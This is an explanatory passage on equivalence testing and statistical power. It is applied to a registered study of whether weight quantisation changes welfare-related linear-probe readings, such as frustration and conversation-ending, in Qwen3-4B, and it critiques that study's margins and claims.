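Suppose the frozen probe classifies 54 of the 60 held-out statements correctly at 16 bits and 52 at 4 bits. At 4 bits it makes four new errors and corrects two old ones. A test comparing these losses and gains gives a p-value of 0.69. A study this small could easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that quantisation had no effect. The estimated change in accuracy is a loss of 3.3 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a loss of 10.0 to a gain of 3.3.

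In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter for her claim. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at least this large in either direction, rather than the usual hypothesis of no change. She rejects it if two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level, show that the change is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper one. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

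With a margin of 5 points, she can't claim equivalence, because her interval extends to a loss of 10. She can't claim a difference either, so the result is inconclusive. With 2,000 statements and the same proportions, the interval would be a loss of 2.2 to 4.5 points. Quantisation would then have a statistically significant effect, but one too small to matter by her own standard.

Equivalence tests usually need more data than researchers expect. If a tenth of the predictions change, with as many becoming correct as becoming wrong, a researcher would need about 340 independent held-out statements for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points. She would need more if several statements are about the same city, because those aren't independent. She also has to set the margin before seeing the results, since any two results are equivalent under a wide enough margin.

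### The Qwen3-4B study

*Study 2 registration* gives a detailed plan for a test of this kind, on whether quantisation changes possible signs of distress inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It concerns model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have states that matter morally. The series began with *Does post-training quantization change welfare-relevant indicators in open-weight language models?*, whose first study looked only at behaviour. That study also included SmolLM3-3B, a model known to degrade under quantisation. A null result for Qwen would have meant little if the analysis had found no effect in SmolLM3-3B either.

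The first study found no detectable change in how often Qwen used a tool that let it end an unpleasant conversation, but at 4 bits its behaviour changed significantly on individual items. The second study therefore looks for changes in the hidden states.

The study compares the 16-bit network with versions whose weights are rounded to 8, 4 and 3 bits. Perplexity on a short text was 18.1 at 16 bits, 18.5 at 8 bits, 21.1 at 4 bits and 511 at 3 bits, so the plan excludes the 3-bit version from the main tests. The study runs the network in different software from the first study, so the plan also checks that the two packages give nearly the same predictions at every precision.

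The main comparison uses fixed-input replay, in which the 16-bit version generates the conversations and every version then processes the same text. If each version generated its own conversations, differences in the hidden states could come from differences in wording. The study averages the layer 18 hidden states over all the tokens in each of the model's turns.

Two frozen linear probes take these averages as input. One predicts whether the model will end the conversation, using only the turns before it does so. The other distinguishes conversations that a larger model scored high on frustration from those it scored low. Their AUROCs on held-out 16-bit data were about 0.95 and 0.88.

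Any probe could plausibly lose some accuracy at 4 bits, so the plan adds control probes that predict which kind of task a conversation is about. The main test uses the control probe whose AUROC was closest to the average AUROC of the two welfare probes, because a probe for a much easier task might withstand rounding better. For the frustration probe, the test statistic is its change in accuracy minus the control probe's change. If the frustration probe loses 6 points on an item and the control probe loses 5, the difference is −1.

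The analysis computes a p-value by randomly flipping the sign of each item's difference, 10,000 times, because positive and negative differences should be equally likely if quantisation affects both probes equally. Each item counts once, however many conversations it produced. According to the plan, the study has an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.0 points between the frustration and control probes, or a change of 1.2 points in the accuracy of the probe for ending conversations.

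The frustration probe's threshold was badly placed from the start, which is a weakness of the design. At 16 bits, the probe's accuracy was only 68% despite an AUROC of 0.88, so a constant shift in its scores could raise its accuracy. The plan therefore includes AUROC as well as accuracy. It doesn't include refitted probes, so if a frozen probe had failed, the study could not have shown whether the property was still decodable in another direction.

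The plan also uses equivalence tests. To claim that hidden states changed while behaviour didn't, a study must find a significant change in hidden states and show that the change in behaviour is within a set margin of zero. The margin is the smallest effect that the study has an 80% chance of detecting, which is 12.7 percentage points for the rate of ending conversations. Tying the margin to the study's sensitivity is convenient but hard to justify, because a smaller study would get a wider margin. It also means that a study has only about a 75% chance of showing equivalence when behaviour hasn't changed at all.

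The main test in *Study 2 results*, which examined probe transfer, found no significant effect. The post presents this under the heading "Representational Geometry Intact", which is a stronger claim than a null result can support. Given the sensitivity calculated in the plan, the result makes large losses specific to the two welfare probes unlikely. But distances, clusters and other directions could change without affecting either probe.

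The averaging over tokens also matters because, if rounding errors vary independently from token to token, averaging over 100 tokens reduces them to a tenth of their size. The researcher records the hidden state for each statement at a single full stop, without averaging, so her probe could fail at 4 bits even though these two did not.
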